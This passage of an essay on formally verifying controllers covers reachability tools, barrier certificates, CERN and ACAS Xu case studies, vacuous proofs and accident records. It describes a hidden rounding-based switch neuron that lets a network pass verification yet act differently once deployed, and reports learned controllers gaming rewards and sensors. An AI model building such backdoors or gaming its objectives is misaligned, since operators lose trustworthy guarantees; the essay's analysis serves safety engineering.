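It seldom goes so smoothly, because a tool usually has to enclose each set in a simpler, slightly larger shape, such as a box. The excess grows from step to step until the boxes touch the unsafe region, even if the real system never would. Daggitt and colleagues write that automatic tools usually give guarantees only for a limited period, and that their performance falls off quickly as the system or the period grows. A yearly competition tests these tools on neural networks that control a simulated plant. In the 2025 round, five tools took on 12 problems (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cover the next round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The field is much smaller than the one for verifying networks on their own.

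But safety has to hold in the closed loop. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. The car is not yet in an unsafe state, but every action now leads to one because of a mistake made several seconds earlier. Checking the network's output at one moment cannot reveal such a mistake unless somebody has already worked out which states inevitably lead to unsafe ones.

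Daggitt and colleagues get a guarantee without a time limit by proving the right half of their formula in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. In their main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road, given that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. For this they need the following from the network, where x₀ is the current sensor reading and x₁ the one before:

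if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

No driver would recognize the inequality as road safety, and a safety engineer who saw only the inequality could hardly tell whether it was the right one. The assumptions about the wind and the sensor are much easier to judge. Someone who knows the road could point out that gusts at the bridge are twice as strong as assumed.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

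Reachability tools often divide the range of each variable into cells. With 100 cells per variable, two variables make 10,000 combinations and six make a trillion. A barrier certificate avoids the division. As Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, explain, it is a function B that assigns a number to each state, together with a threshold η that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Three conditions are enough for safety:

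- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state x.
- B(x) > η for every unsafe state x.
- B(x′) ≤ B(x) whenever B(x) ≤ η and x′ is a state that can follow x.

A system that starts on the low side of the threshold can then never cross it. For the basin, the obvious choice B(h) = h fails the third condition, since the water is allowed to rise while the pump is off. B(h) = max(h, 5) with η = 5 works. It equals 5 at every permitted level, stays at 5 because the level stays permitted, and exceeds 5 only where the level is unsafe. (To cover the time between decisions, the condition has to hold for those states too, and here it does.)

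Engineers can prove stability in a similar way by finding a Lyapunov function V. This function is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists, the system must settle at its target.

Finding the function is the hard part, and researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the three conditions hold, so a verifier has to check them over the whole region. This check was the task in the competition's safety-certificate problems, and half of those cases failed. Samari and colleagues also point out that failure to find a barrier certificate is inconclusive. The system may be unsafe, or it may be safe for reasons that this kind of function cannot express.

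### Leaves on the screen

In autumn, leaves collect on the screen in front of this invented station's pump. The operators expect this and rake them off. One night nobody clears the screen, and the pump moves 0.4 m³/s instead of 0.6. The water level is at 5 m, the highest the proof allows. The controller reads the level correctly and runs the pump, as it should. But water comes in at 0.5 m³/s, so the level rises by (0.5 − 0.4) × 60 / 50 = 0.12 m a minute and passes the top of the 5.5 m wall after a little over four minutes.

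The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, as with the worn brake on Jackson's lift. With 0.5 m³/s coming in and 0.4 going out, the basin would have overflowed under any controller. Preventing this required something outside the control loop, such as a raked screen, a second pump or a closed inlet. A runtime monitor that compared the measured level with the expected fall might have warned somebody, but that person would still have had to go to the site.

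The same arithmetic shows how wrong the assumption can be before the guarantee fails. The level stays at or below 5 m as long as the pump moves at least 0.5 m³/s, so the pump can lose up to one sixth of its capacity, but the leaves reduced it by a third. Any operator of the station could have said whether the pump ever delivers less than 0.5 m³/s, but without the proof an engineer might not have known to ask.

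### CERN's cooling towers

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried neural network verification on real industrial equipment. Fernández Adiego's slides, *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*, report that the laboratory has more than 3,000 programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged industrial computers that run control loops. The slides also include a sample specification for a PLC program, labeled "ambiguous and incomplete".

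The towers that cool water for the Large Hadron Collider have a controller that chooses between three modes (fan on, water sprayed without the fan, or bypass) and sets the fan speed. It has to keep the outgoing water's temperature within strict limits while using as little energy as possible. Engineers had designed a controller that uses a model of the towers to solve an optimization problem at each step. This takes more memory and computing power than a PLC has, so they trained a small neural network to imitate that controller. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checks a preliminary version of the network, which takes three temperatures as input and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

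Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked six properties and found counterexamples for five, but only two of these revealed faults. With the fan mode selected, the fan could run outside its permitted range of 60–100%, and a rise in all three temperatures could make the controller leave the fan mode. The team ran a counterexample on a simulated PLC and confirmed that the fault was in the network. Of the other three properties, two tested whether each mode and each range of fan speed can occur at all, so a counterexample showed that it can. The third was used to find where a small change in temperature switches the mode, which has to happen somewhere.

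The specialized verifier, nnenum, took less than a second per property, but it could not handle a property that involves both the mode and the fan speed. CERN's tool, PLCverif, works on the PLC code itself and could express every property, but it took 41 minutes to check the fan-speed rule. Because the inputs have one decimal place and narrow ranges, the researchers could also try all 273,921 combinations, which took under five minutes. Testing every combination would become impractical with a few more inputs.

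None of the six properties requires the outgoing water to stay within its temperature limits, which is what the towers are for. The researchers checked parts of S(N) and left the right half of the formula, about towers, weather and water, to future work. The input ranges are also domain assumptions. In Fernández Adiego's example, the three temperatures lie within 20–25, 23–27 and 8–21 degrees. The people who ran the towers through the last heat wave are the ones to ask whether the temperatures stay within those ranges in such weather.

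Daggitt and colleagues list the CERN towers among the applications in which neural controllers have proven effective. That seems premature, because Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) state in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* that the network had not yet been deployed.

### ACAS Xu

Researchers have verified the neural controller for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, more often than any other. An early prototype used a very large lookup table, and engineers compressed the table into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

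In 2017 researchers wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and began to check them. The calculations took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes the 186 cases in the table above. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per case. The networks do not have all the properties that people wanted, since 47 cases were refuted. But the properties hold in most cases, and for years checking them was the standard demonstration that neural network verification works.

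The system is meant to prevent collisions, however, and even all ten properties together do not imply that it will. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines the closed loop, in which the advice changes the flight path and the new position changes the advice. The method works backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. It found encounters in which the aircraft collide even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight ahead.

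The basin and ACAS Xu fail for different reasons. At the basin, the specification implied the requirement for the plant as modelled, but the model was wrong about the pump. With ACAS Xu, the collisions happen inside the model. Proofs about the network had covered S(N), but nobody had shown that S was enough for R. Engineers can find this second kind of fault from the model alone, by trying to prove that S implies R, but finding the first kind requires someone who knows about the leaves.

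### From the verified network to the computer in the plant

A proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. It comes to 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights and inputs can give different outputs.

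The 2026 competition shows that this happens in practice. On 50 cases involving a car's adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one case therefore had both a proof and a counterexample, and the organizers penalized neither side. Rounding is the likely explanation. Under the new rules, a counterexample that misses the forbidden output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and processor type used to check counterexamples, but they admit that this only makes borderline results reproducible and does not make them true on every machine.

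For an honestly trained network, engineers can usually allow for rounding by adding a margin. In the basin example, they could require y > 0.01 instead of y > 0, and the network would still pass. A malicious developer is harder to guard against. They could hide a sum like the one above in a neuron with very large weights, so that the neuron acts as a switch that is off in the verifier's arithmetic and on in the plant's. The proof would then succeed even though the network behaves differently once deployed.

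Translation adds further differences between the verified network and the one on the PLC. To use nnenum, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to copy the weights by hand into another format, split the network in two and drop its last layer. The verifier also used different number types from the PLC. They recommend running every counterexample on a simulated PLC. This catches false alarms but not faults that exist only on the PLC, because the verifier produces no counterexamples for those.

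### Can a model of the physical world support a guarantee?

Researchers disagree about how much to expect of such proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. These correspond closely to Zave and Jackson's D, R and ⊢. Dalrymple and colleagues openly acknowledge that the proof is relative to the world model, and they allow the model to contain probabilities and represent its own uncertainty.

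Andrew Dickson replied in the same year that nobody should expect strong guarantees about the physical world. He argued that a proof concerns symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that anyone could calculate with for a system of realistic size. The starting conditions are also hard to measure precisely enough. He thought engineers would at best get guarantees about rough approximations.

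Supporters of the approach answer that physics does supply the rules, since the known laws of particles and gravity cover everything in ordinary life and each branch of engineering has tested models based on them. They add that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible. Sceptics respond that the approximations connecting particle physics to equipment such as pumps hold only under limited conditions, and that each is made for one purpose. They say engineers rely mostly on measurements and build in generous margins to cover the effects they can't model.

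The evidence from control engineering mostly supports the sceptics' description of practice. Samari and colleagues, who favor formal methods, write that accurate models are often unavailable, and that those that exist tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use. They survey a few hundred articles on a possible solution, deriving guarantees from recorded data. Some of these guarantees are statistical and hold with a stated confidence. Others assume a limit on how sharply the plant's behavior can change between two recorded points. Both kinds require recordings that represent the conditions in which the plant will run, so a guarantee based on data from May to September is of little use in November.

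But the argument about physics doesn't matter for the basin. The model of the water is excellent, since its only assumption is that water stays in the basin until it flows out. Physics could also predict how much a given mat of leaves slows a pump, but nobody could derive from it that there are trees upstream and that the screen clogs every autumn. Dickson is right that the model will be incomplete, though the missing part here is easy to model once somebody has mentioned it. Dalrymple's side has a good answer to that, because operators can read and correct a written world model but not the assumptions inside a trained network.

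Supporters also predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, and Vibecheck's success fits that prediction. If it holds generally, engineers will spend less of their effort on the proof and more on W, S and R.

### What cannot be proved and what nobody specified

Proof has limits, which people sometimes cite as the reason verified systems fail. Kresse and colleagues recall a 1995 result about hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with switching, as a basin and a pump do. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, exactly which states are reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Particular cases can still be solved, as the basin example was in three steps, but every general tool will sometimes have to return "unknown".

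Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so random-looking data have high complexity. Let x record one input to an AI system, its output and the policy in force, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that any fixed, sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n exceeds some threshold. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through the system's proofs and print the x from the first such proof it found, which contradicts K(x) > n.

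Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This seems to go further than the theorem, because the obstacle is proving that a case has high complexity. A level reading with a long string of random decimals has high complexity, which a proof system may be unable to prove, but checking whether the pump ran at that level still takes a single comparison. For policies that a program can evaluate case by case, a verifier can certify each compliant case whatever its complexity. Limits like Hasan's matter for questions about all possible behavior, where undecidability had already ruled out a complete method.

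When a tool reaches one of these limits, it returns no proof, so the engineers know they have no guarantee. They can then simplify the controller, add a margin or keep the old controller. This can be expensive and may keep a good controller out of service, but it doesn't give anyone a false guarantee. If the specification or the assumptions omit something, the tool still returns a correct proof, and the engineers get no warning of the omission.

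## How a faulty controller can be proven safe

Some defects in a specification leave traces in the model that a tool can find if an engineer runs the right check. In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) analyze two modelling errors that allow an unsafe controller to be proven safe even though the proof is correct. Their example is an automated car, and the assumptions that cause the problem look sensible.

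### An obstacle that has to move

The car must stop before any obstacle in its lane. Write x for the car's position, v for its speed and c for the position of the obstacle, so that the requirement is x ≤ c. The model repeats four steps:

1. The environment chooses c.
2. A nominal controller, which does the ordinary driving and may be a learned one, requests an acceleration a.
3. A safety controller passes the request on or replaces it with hard braking.
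4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

The proof treats the nominal controller as a black box and relies on the safety controller, which has the final decision.

No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore assume that the environment always leaves enough room to brake at a rate b:

c − x ≥ v²/(2b)

The model is written in differential dynamic logic, where such an assumption excludes from the model any course of events in which it is false. The proof therefore doesn't cover those events.

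The safety controller in this example contains a mistake. It accepts a request if the car, even at its greatest acceleration A, would not pass the obstacle within the next T seconds:

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2

The safety controller never checks whether the car could still stop after the interval T. Suppose T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s², and the car is standing 1 m from the obstacle. The nominal controller requests 1.8 m/s². The safety controller accepts this because even 2 m/s² would carry the car only 1 m. One second later, the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s, with 0.1 m to go. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 m to stop. Stopping in 0.1 m would require braking at 16.2 m/s², far beyond what a road car can do.

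The car doesn't crash in the model, because the next round begins with the assumption about the environment, which now requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 m ahead. This excludes every run in which the obstacle stays where it was, so it has to jump forward by at least 0.44 m. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, therefore proves that the car never passes the obstacle, using x ≤ c as the invariant. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller "exploiting", because its safety depends on the environment moving the obstacle out of its way. They add that a runtime monitor wouldn't help, since the assumption only becomes false once the car is already too close.

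Their remedy is an extra condition on the invariant. Let ζ be the invariant, s the state of the plant, e the environment's current choice and R a set of moves that the environment must always be free to make:

ρ ≡ ∀s ∀e ∀e′ (ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e′) → ⟨env⟩(e = e′))

The brackets in ⟨env⟩ mean that the environment has at least one permitted way to bring about what follows. The formula therefore means that wherever the invariant holds, the environment can make any move in R without violating its assumptions. For the car, R contains every move from c to a c′ with c ≤ c′, so the obstacle may stay put or move away. The prover can't supply R, so it has to come from an engineer who knows which moves real obstacles make.

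The invariant x ≤ c fails this condition, and the car at 0.1 m is a counterexample. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(c − x), states that the car can still stop in time. It satisfies ρ, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof fails, as it should. A correct controller also reserves the braking distance:

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

In the example this comes to 1.67 m, so with only 1 m available the car doesn't set off. The stronger invariant also describes the set of all states from which some controller could keep the car safe. Control engineers have formulas for that set in simple systems, which saves some guessing.

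### A controller with nothing to do

Suppose an engineer adds the assumption that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one period than its braking distance. The environment already keeps the obstacle at least a braking distance away. Together these assumptions guarantee that the car never passes the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. KeYmaera X proves the requirement even after someone deletes the safety controller. Selvaraj and colleagues call this safety controller "unchallenged".

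The same thing could happen at the pumping station. Suppose an engineer reviews two years of records, finds that the inflow never exceeded the room left in the basin, and adds this to the model as a domain assumption. The level then can't exceed 5 m, so even a controller that never starts the pump passes the proof. The records are accurate, but the engineer has attributed to the weather a limit that operators maintained by closing an inlet gate whenever the basin was nearly full.

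To rule this out, the invariant must break somewhere when the controller is missing. With aux for the nominal controller, the condition is

∃s ∃e ∃a (ζ ∧ ⟨env; aux; plant⟩ ¬ζ)

This can be awkward to prove for a large model, so the second theorem of Selvaraj and colleagues uses a version that separates the request from the movement:

ψ ≡ ∃s ∃e ∃a₁ (ζ(s, e, a₁) ∧ ⟨env; aux⟩(¬ζ(s, e, a) ∧ ⟨plant⟩ ¬ζ(s, e, a₁)))

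For the car, ζ(s, e, a) means that the car could still stop in time after T seconds at acceleration a. If a₁ is the braking rate −b, ζ(s, e, a₁) means that the car can stop in time from where it is now. So ψ requires a situation in which the car can stop in time, the nominal controller may request an acceleration after which it could not, and the resulting movement can take the car to a state from which it cannot stop in time.

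Engineers often check a model by proving that at least one course of events satisfies the requirement. This check detects contradictory assumptions, since they leave no possible course of events. It misses the unchallenged controller, because plenty of safe journeys remain. The condition ψ is stricter, but one challenging situation satisfies it, so a model could pass and still exclude nearly every case that matters.

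These are the results from KeYmaera X for the car:

| Model | Invariant | Added condition | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | x ≤ c | None | Yes |
| Exploiting controller | x ≤ c | Environment stays free | No, invariant too weak |
| Exploiting controller | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | Environment stays free | No, controller breaks the invariant |
| Unchallenged controller | x ≤ c | None | Yes |
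| Unchallenged controller | x ≤ c | Controller is needed | No |
| Correct controller | x ≤ c | None | Yes |
| Correct controller | x ≤ c | Both | No, invariant too weak |
| Correct controller | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | Both | Yes |

Without the added conditions, all three models pass, and nothing in the prover's answer distinguishes the good one.

Selvaraj and colleagues also applied the conditions to Platzer and Quesel's model of part of the European Train Control System, which had been verified in 2009. In that model, a radio block controller, which serves as the environment, gives each train a position and the highest speed it may have beyond that point. A protection unit on the train brakes when the remaining distance gets too short. Both conditions were proved in KeYmaera X, so the original result does not depend on the radio block controller behaving favorably or on the protection unit doing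 nothing. Selvaraj and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Platzer and Quesel had derived their invariant by asking whether the train could still be controlled. However, the model treats the braking rate b as a fixed number, and neither condition concerns its value, so a train that brakes more weakly on wet leaves could overrun its limit even with both conditions proved.

### Vacuity checks

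Hardware engineers met a related problem in model checking, in which a tool checks whether a property holds in every state of a model. The property "if the pump trips, the standby pump starts within ten seconds" holds in any model where the pump never trips, even if the standby pump cannot start. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning it succeeds because its assumptions exclude the cases that matter.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues published an efficient method for detecting vacuity in 2001, and that two years later Kupferman and Vardi called a formula vacuous if it holds but some part of it has no effect on the outcome. A tool can test this by replacing the part with something impossible. The pump property then becomes "if the pump trips, the impossible happens", which is true only if the pump never trips. If the model also passes this stricter version, the standby pump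 had no effect on the original result. Commercial model checkers now run such checks as standard.

Engineers can look for vacuity before they have a model. In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) give an example of two requirements for a driver's button. The first states that if somebody presses the button for more than five seconds, an assistance function must not stay off for more than ten. The second states that nobody ever presses it for more than three. The two are consistent, but the first never applies. Post and colleagues checked more than 200 requirements for ten automotive components at Bosch. Eight components had no vacuity, one had a single case, and their program could not handle the tenth. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the idea to signal temporal logic (STL),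 a formal language for describing how measured values may change over time.

*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, points out that the people who run these tools do not regard every case of vacuity as a problem. A rule about what to do when a relief valve opens, for instance, should ideally never apply.

It can be hard to tell a harmless case from a bad one when the controller is learned. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) uses a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it steps on a square marked "act", later visit one marked "reset". Two routes of eight moves reach the goal. One passes through both marked squares, and the other avoids "act". Both earn the same reward and satisfy the specification with probability one, but only the first shows that the agent can do the reset. Similarly, a controller trained on a simulator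 in which pumps never trip would satisfy the standby rule without ever having to act on it, until a real pump tripped.

A controller can also satisfy its specification by making its own assumptions fail. This happens in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs the controller from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. In their formal example, the controller must grant every request in the next step, on the assumption that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats one before it is granted. If the controller never grants anything, the user cannot make another request without repeating an ungranted one, so the assumption fails and the specification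 is satisfied.

Some specifications let a controller win by making one of their assumptions fail. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and call this a common problem, and Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2018), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, write that synthesis tools often produce controllers that win this way. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include a test for the problem in their software for robots. The test replaces the controller's goal with an impossible one and searches again for a winning strategy. If one still exists, it can only win by making an assumption fail. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, construct controllers that don't break the assumptions even where they could.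 Conner and colleagues also found strategies that met their specifications but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal, so they check each finished strategy as well.

All of these checks compare one part of a model with another, so an assumption can pass them all and still be false. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a toy forklift whose specification assumed that turning would clear the distance sensor. The assumption was consistent with the rest of the specification, and it was hardly vacuous, since the forklift turned whenever something blocked it. The developers inspected the synthesized controller and were satisfied. Then the forklift drove into a corner of the room, turned 90 degrees, faced the other wall and stopped. The developers found that an accurate assumption was too complicated to express in the tool's language.

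The first condition of Selvaraj and colleagues could in principle have exposed this, but only if someone had included "still blocked after turning" among the moves in R, and anyone who had thought of that would have corrected the assumption anyway. The pump capacity assumed for the basin is also consistent and non-vacuous, but it is false when there are leaves on the screen.

### Does learning make a gap more dangerous?

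An engineer could easily have written the faulty safety controller by hand, but many AI researchers expect gaps in a specification to do more harm when the controller is learned. Training searches for the highest-scoring behavior that the specification permits, while an engineer also follows unwritten habits. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes an early statement by Stuart Russell that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

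The basin's specification allows any level up to 5 m. An engineer setting up a conventional loop might hold the water near 3 m out of a habit of leaving some room. A learned controller rewarded for using cheap electricity scores higher if it lets the basin fill to 5 m during the expensive hours. Both controllers satisfy the specification. On the night of the clogged screen, the water would take about 21 minutes to reach the top of the wall from 3 m, but only four from 5 m. The unwritten margin gave somebody time to drive out and rake the screen.

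*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) shows the effect in a simulated humanoid robot. If the reward has no term for a joint, the joint's position depends on how it affects the rest of the score. If those effects consistently favor one direction, the best position is the joint's limit. Bora had removed a penalty on turning the waist because the settings came from a different robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit in 100% of steps. The logged statistics were better than those of the corrected version, with falls at 2.8% against 5.3%, so someone who looked only at those statistics would have chosen the faulty version.

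In another of Bora's tests, the robot had to lift a leg, and training moved on to a harder stage whenever the average error across joints and time stayed below 0.25 radians. The hip needed for the lift missed its target by 59°, about one radian, but the average error was only 0.06–0.07 radians, so the robot still met the threshold. A rule against falling made no difference, because the robot kept both feet on the ground and didn't fall.

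Simulators add another kind of gap. In an early experiment in *The Open Ant* (2026), a four-legged robot earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering its feet, which the physical robot could not reproduce. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a worse case with simulators learned from recordings. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Controllers trained in the single-network simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside those simulators and in all 80 episodes outside them. A well-run plant's archives have the same problem, because they contain years of normal operation and very few accidents. The agents at the Fadhili gas plant also learned on a simulator, though nothing in the published accounts suggests a failure of this sort.

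Learners can also gain reward from faulty sensors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated running robot whose sensor fails when the front of its body dips low at high speed, and the failure raises the robot's score. The learner that received this bonus did worse on the true measure than one that never received it. Similarly, if a level sensor's reading sticks low under foam, training on that reading might favor actions that keep the foam in place.

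Theoretical results are more mixed than these cases suggest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with limited resources and gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic objective. But that objective is contrived, and according to the paper, the most natural ones are likely to be well aligned if they have to meet a strong enough condition. Experimental results are also mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), three of four flawed objectives for controlling traffic led to misaligned behavior, while the fourth, which penalized acceleration too little, did not.

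It's also unclear how often this happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, and argues that newer, more general models have not removed the problem. People contribute such accounts because they are surprising, so the collection can't provide a rate. The measured cases above come mostly from simulated robots with many joints, which have far more ways to misbehave than a controller for two valves on a distillation column.

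Exploitation also doesn't require learning. The synthesis tools that make their own assumptions fail contain no neural network, but they search all permitted behaviors, much as reinforcement learning does. A network trained to imitate an existing controller, like the one for CERN's cooling towers, does no such search and mostly reproduces the behavior of the controller it copies.

Developers can also put some of the unwritten norms back. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems for learned control of power grids, includes rules of thumb and safety constraints drawn from grid operators' expertise. Alternatively, developers can leave the learned controller as it is and put a verified safety controller behind it. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), by three of the four researchers who analyzed the exploiting controller, concludes that this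 can guarantee safety. The guarantee covers only the requirement that the safety controller enforces. For example, a safety controller that only keeps the basin below 5 m does not limit the number of surges to the treatment works.

How much an engineer's unwritten norms help depends on what the specification leaves out. Most engineers know without being told that a pump shouldn't start sixty times an hour and that a basin shouldn't stand full. A learned controller is probably more dangerous here, because nothing in its training replaces that knowledge. But an engineer who has never worked at the station wouldn't know about the dairy's foam, so a conventional controller could have the same gap. For local facts like this, the main difference is that a conventional loop tends to keep the plant near conditions operators have seen before. An optimizer may find a cheaper way to run the plant in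 conditions nobody has seen, where operators don't know what to watch for.

Bora's remedy is to give every joint the controller can move either a target or a penalty for straying, along with a barrier before its limit. At a pumping station, this would mean limiting the number of pump starts, the rate of change of the flow and the time the basin spends nearly full, even where nobody can name a specific danger. The savings that came from using up those margins would be lost.

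## What failure records show about incomplete requirements

Many of the gaps described so far were found in simulators or invented examples. Records of real failures show how incomplete requirements compare with other causes of trouble in working equipment. The collections are small, mostly old, and not about AI, but in nearly all of them, many failures involved flawed specifications and assumptions.

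### Accident files and test reports

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, analyzed 34 incidents involving control systems and gave each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentages, which correspond to these numbers of incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
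| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification accounts for more than twice as many incidents as any other cause. Specification, design and implementation faults, all present before the systems were first switched on, together account for about three-fifths of the failures.

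HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet meant to raise awareness, and HSE did not collect its incidents to estimate a rate. The cases show that people could have prevented obvious defects. A missing line in a specification illustrates this well, so such cases may have been more likely to be included. The analysis also dates from the first edition, in 1995. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share with specification as the primary cause could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Analysts also had to choose a single primary cause for each incident. If a tank overflows because it has one level sensor and no backup, one analyst may blame the specification and another the design.

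*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) reports the safety-related software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. An error counted as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors came mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

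A test log is less selective than a booklet of accidents because it includes errors that never hurt anyone, but it contains only the errors that the tests triggered. If neither the requirements writers nor the test writers thought of a situation, any error it causes is missing from the 209 as well. Engineers discover some of these omissions later. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated or embedded systems keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterward.

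### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that, unlike the software in those two counts, had been formally verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, feeding the servers damaged network traffic and disk errors, and checking whether a bug in one system also existed in the others.

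"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols, which are the difficult part and the main subject of the proofs. Known bugs in mature unverified systems include many protocol errors, so the proofs evidently helped prevent them.

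Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false domain assumptions about computers. Verdi's developers assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but sometimes only part of it had arrived, and the server crashed. Chapar used a published algorithm whose designers had assumed a reliable network. Its servers, however, exchanged updates over a connection that can lose messages or deliver them twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. A network engineer could have warned about this. The assumption probably survived because it came with the algorithm and nobody compared it with the connection in use.

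One crash happened inside code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use, and a server ran out of stack memory when another server, which had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, tried to catch up.

The specification bugs were harder to notice because the programs worked. IronFleet carries out each request only once even if it arrives twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In a plant, a command to open a valve by another 5% should obviously not run twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment saying so to the code. In Chapar, one check in a client program repeated a condition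 the program had already tested, so it could never fail.

Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to support precise percentages, and Fonseca and colleagues say they may have missed others, particularly outside the code and specifications they concentrated on. None of the three systems controls a machine. Still, IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

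### The braking logic at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The braking controller, which was not AI, correctly applied fixed conditions that engineers had written.

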